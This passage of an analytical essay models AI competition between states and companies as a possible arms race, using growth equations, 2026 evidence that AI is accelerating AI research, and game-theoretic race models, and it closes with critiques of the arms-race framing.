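Here x is a state's AI capability, c is the productivity of its research and a is the rate at which capability loses value. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Before subtracting losses, doubling x raises yearly progress by 41% if φ is 0.5, by 100% if φ is 1 and by 183% if φ is 1.5. The table shows how x changes from a starting value of 1 when c is 0.2 and a is 0.1.

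| φ | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 13 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.7 | Settles at 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 148 | Grows 10% a year for ever |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 140 | – | Becomes infinite in year 14 |

The last row means that nothing in the equation stops the growth. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a shortage or a political decision would have to stop it. With φ at 1.5, the stock also grows without limit from any start above 0.25, while a smaller stock shrinks to nothing.

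The equation has no term for a rival, so all three paths would stay the same if both governments stopped fearing each other or if their fear had a strict maximum. Rivalry could still matter by bringing more money into research, which raises c, or by pushing a state past the threshold of 0.25.

Even the plateau in the first row depends on capability losing its value. If a is zero, the stock reaches 36 after 50 years and never levels off. Similarly, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that diminishing returns alone cannot halt progress in the standard growth models. It describes a path on which growth accelerates as AI takes over research from people, then approaches a steady but very fast rate because each generation of AI still takes time to build. Capability itself reaches a limit only later.

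*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more detailed growth model with a threshold much like φ = 1. The model measures the returns to research with r*. If r* is 1.2, each additional 1% of cumulative research raises the growth rate by 0.2%, so progress accelerates, while an r* of 0.8 lowers the growth rate by the same amount. The strength of the feedback depends on the weaker of two effects of better technology, which are how much it adds to effective compute and how quickly it shrinks the share of research that only people can do. Cheap AI labour alone therefore does not make the feedback strong if people remain a bottleneck.

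### What the evidence shows about φ

If φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate should rise as capability rises. METR reported such an increase in November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

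This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it does not give a value for φ. Even if each point on the index stands for the same percentage gain in capability, we would need to know what that percentage is. Ignoring losses and changes in other inputs, if the growth rate of capability doubled, φ would be about 1.3 if capability grew tenfold over the same period and about 1.15 if it grew a hundredfold.

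A single doubling also does not show that growth will keep accelerating, because a new method can move progress from one steady rate to another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers trained these models with more reinforcement learning and ran them with more computing power. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration.

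Reports of individual productivity are harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Still, both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time, the total speedup would be only about 2.2 times. Any further speedup would have to come from the other 45%.

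METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine the question themselves.

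OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, points in the same direction. Loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 in 2026. METR calculated that it had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022–25, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. In the equation, that is mostly a rise in c. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so METR's figure compares recent progress with a nearly flat period. Pachocki expects a stronger effect from AI research later, possibly from 2027.

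OpenAI's figures on research tasks measure how much research AI can take over, not how much faster the resulting models improve. In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied.

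The combined evidence makes it plausible that φ is currently above 1 for AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but suggests the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. None of these measures tracks military power, which could level off earlier if armed forces cannot use what the companies develop.

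### Rivalry or commerce?

The United States and China have reacted to each other most clearly over chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing their military uses. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. A year later it set up its third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

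Richardson's equations do not cover export controls. In the equations, a state that fears its rival adds to its own stock of arms, whereas export controls are meant to lower the rival's ceiling. The controls may lower China's ceiling for some years and still lead to a higher one later, if China responds by building an industry that no longer needs American technology.

Official language is weaker evidence. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a belief in the United States that a race is already under way. But Katzke and Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this idea had not significantly influenced American military or industrial policy at the time. The usual aim was a general technological lead over China,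 which does not require a race to build one particular system.

Military budgets do not settle the question either. China has kept its military spending at a steady share of national income, so its total spending shows no special effort. On the battlefield, Russia and Ukraine clearly respond to each other's drones. Kempkey and colleagues argue that such wars speed up military AI, which in turn feeds racing between great powers, but they are more confident in one of these steps than the other.

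Commercial demand explains the growth of total compute more directly. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold per year. More revenue pays for more compute, which helps the companies earn more.

This acceleration can happen even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one company earns $90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd finds a similar pattern, with Anthropic growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total. An analyst could easily mistake this shift in shares for a φ above 1.

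Companies also react to each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Yet METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies would still compete for customers and investors even if relations with China improved.

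A sharp fall in AI revenue would help to show whether commerce or rivalry drives the build-up. Companies in both countries would cancel data centres if commerce drives it, while governments would step in to pay for them if rivalry does. Until then, rivalry explains export controls and the military's share of AI better than it explains the total amount of compute.

### What formal models of AI races assume

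*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) names Richardson's work as an inspiration. It caps each country's financial return at one billion units but sets no maximum on its level of development. Once a country leads, its development grows by 20% a month, or almost ninefold a year. If the equations are followed past the point where returns reach the cap, costs overtake returns after about 21 months. The country then has a 10% chance each month of dropping out, so financial failure can end its growth, but the growth never levels off.

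Countries in this model react to their own market shares and to a rival's financial dominance, but the equations don't represent military threats. Domination is supposed to mean capturing almost all of the world's returns, but because every country can reach the cap, the United States, China and Germany all "dominate" in six of the ten simulations.

A model with a boundary between containment and runaway growth comes from Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. It describes cyber attackers and the defenders of financial institutions, not two states. If A is the attacker's capability and P is the defender's stock of preventive measures, the equations with their illustrative numbers are

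dA/dt = A(0.5e^(−P) − 0.1)

dP/dt = 0.3 − 0.5A

Prevention slows the attacker by removing weaknesses that would make new capabilities worth having, while a more capable attacker opens new weaknesses. Attacker capability (A) and prevention (P) both stay constant when A is 0.6 and P is about 1.6, but this equilibrium is unstable. Near it, to stay on the safe side of the boundary, the defender needs about 0.29 more prevention for every extra 0.1 of attacker capability.

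On one side of the boundary, the attacker's capability dwindles. On the other, prevention runs out, and capability then grows without limit at a continuous rate of 40% per unit of time. The attacker's growth rate therefore has a maximum, but its capability doesn't level off at a high level in either case. To describe two states, the model would have to treat each as both attacker and defender, and let each one's investment depend on the other's. The boundary is still useful because it shows how early prevention might work where later prevention fails.

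*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. An extra unit of capability is always worth the same, whether the rival has 10 units or 10,000, so no state ever has enough. This would be true even if ψ were zero. In the formula, rivalry makes one side's progress harmful to the other. If ψ is 1 and both sides progress equally, neither becomes more secure, though both have given up safety to make that progress.

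Katzke and Futerman reach a different conclusion by assuming that states would prefer mutual restraint, a situation they call a trust dilemma. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and restraint while its rival races at 0. A state then does better by racing only if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of racing. Inspections that lower this estimate could end the race without either side reaching a limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

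The danger of developing AI could itself slow a build-up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research by any developer adds to a shared risk of disaster, so the more research they do, the stronger their reason to stop. But a developer that considers only its own losses will stop too late for everyone else, and the model assumes that the profits and risks of a new capability appear only after a delay. Unlike a shortage of electricity, the danger stops developers only if they take it seriously.

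### Does the arms-race frame mislead?

Some researchers object that there is no single AI race to model. Kreps and colleagues note that the contributors to their collection do not share one definition of the race, and cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. A model with one variable x for each side could not show, for example, that a country leads in chips, lags in using AI across its economy and has no interest in building superintelligence.

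Sarah Kreps argues that AGI would be more a "cognitive infrastructure" than a weapon, and that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. On this view, faster and more open development might reduce the risk of war. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because competitors already neglect safety and security to keep up. If a ceiling were imposed, approaching it slowly could prolong the most dangerous period on Kreps's view, but Brundage's argument implies that it would give developers time to make their systems safe.

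Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe keep the term "arms race" but doubt that traditional arms control can work. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors could verify a limit only by looking into a state's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Governments could then respond to each other's military systems instead of fearing every data centre, though the cartel would not cap anyone's compute.

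The arms-race frame fits autonomous weapons better than AI as a whole, since armies do buy drones in response to enemy drones. Applying it to all AI can also help create the race it describes. A government that counts a rival's commercial data centres as weapons will overestimate y, the rival's level of arms, and its response gives the rival a real reason to arm.
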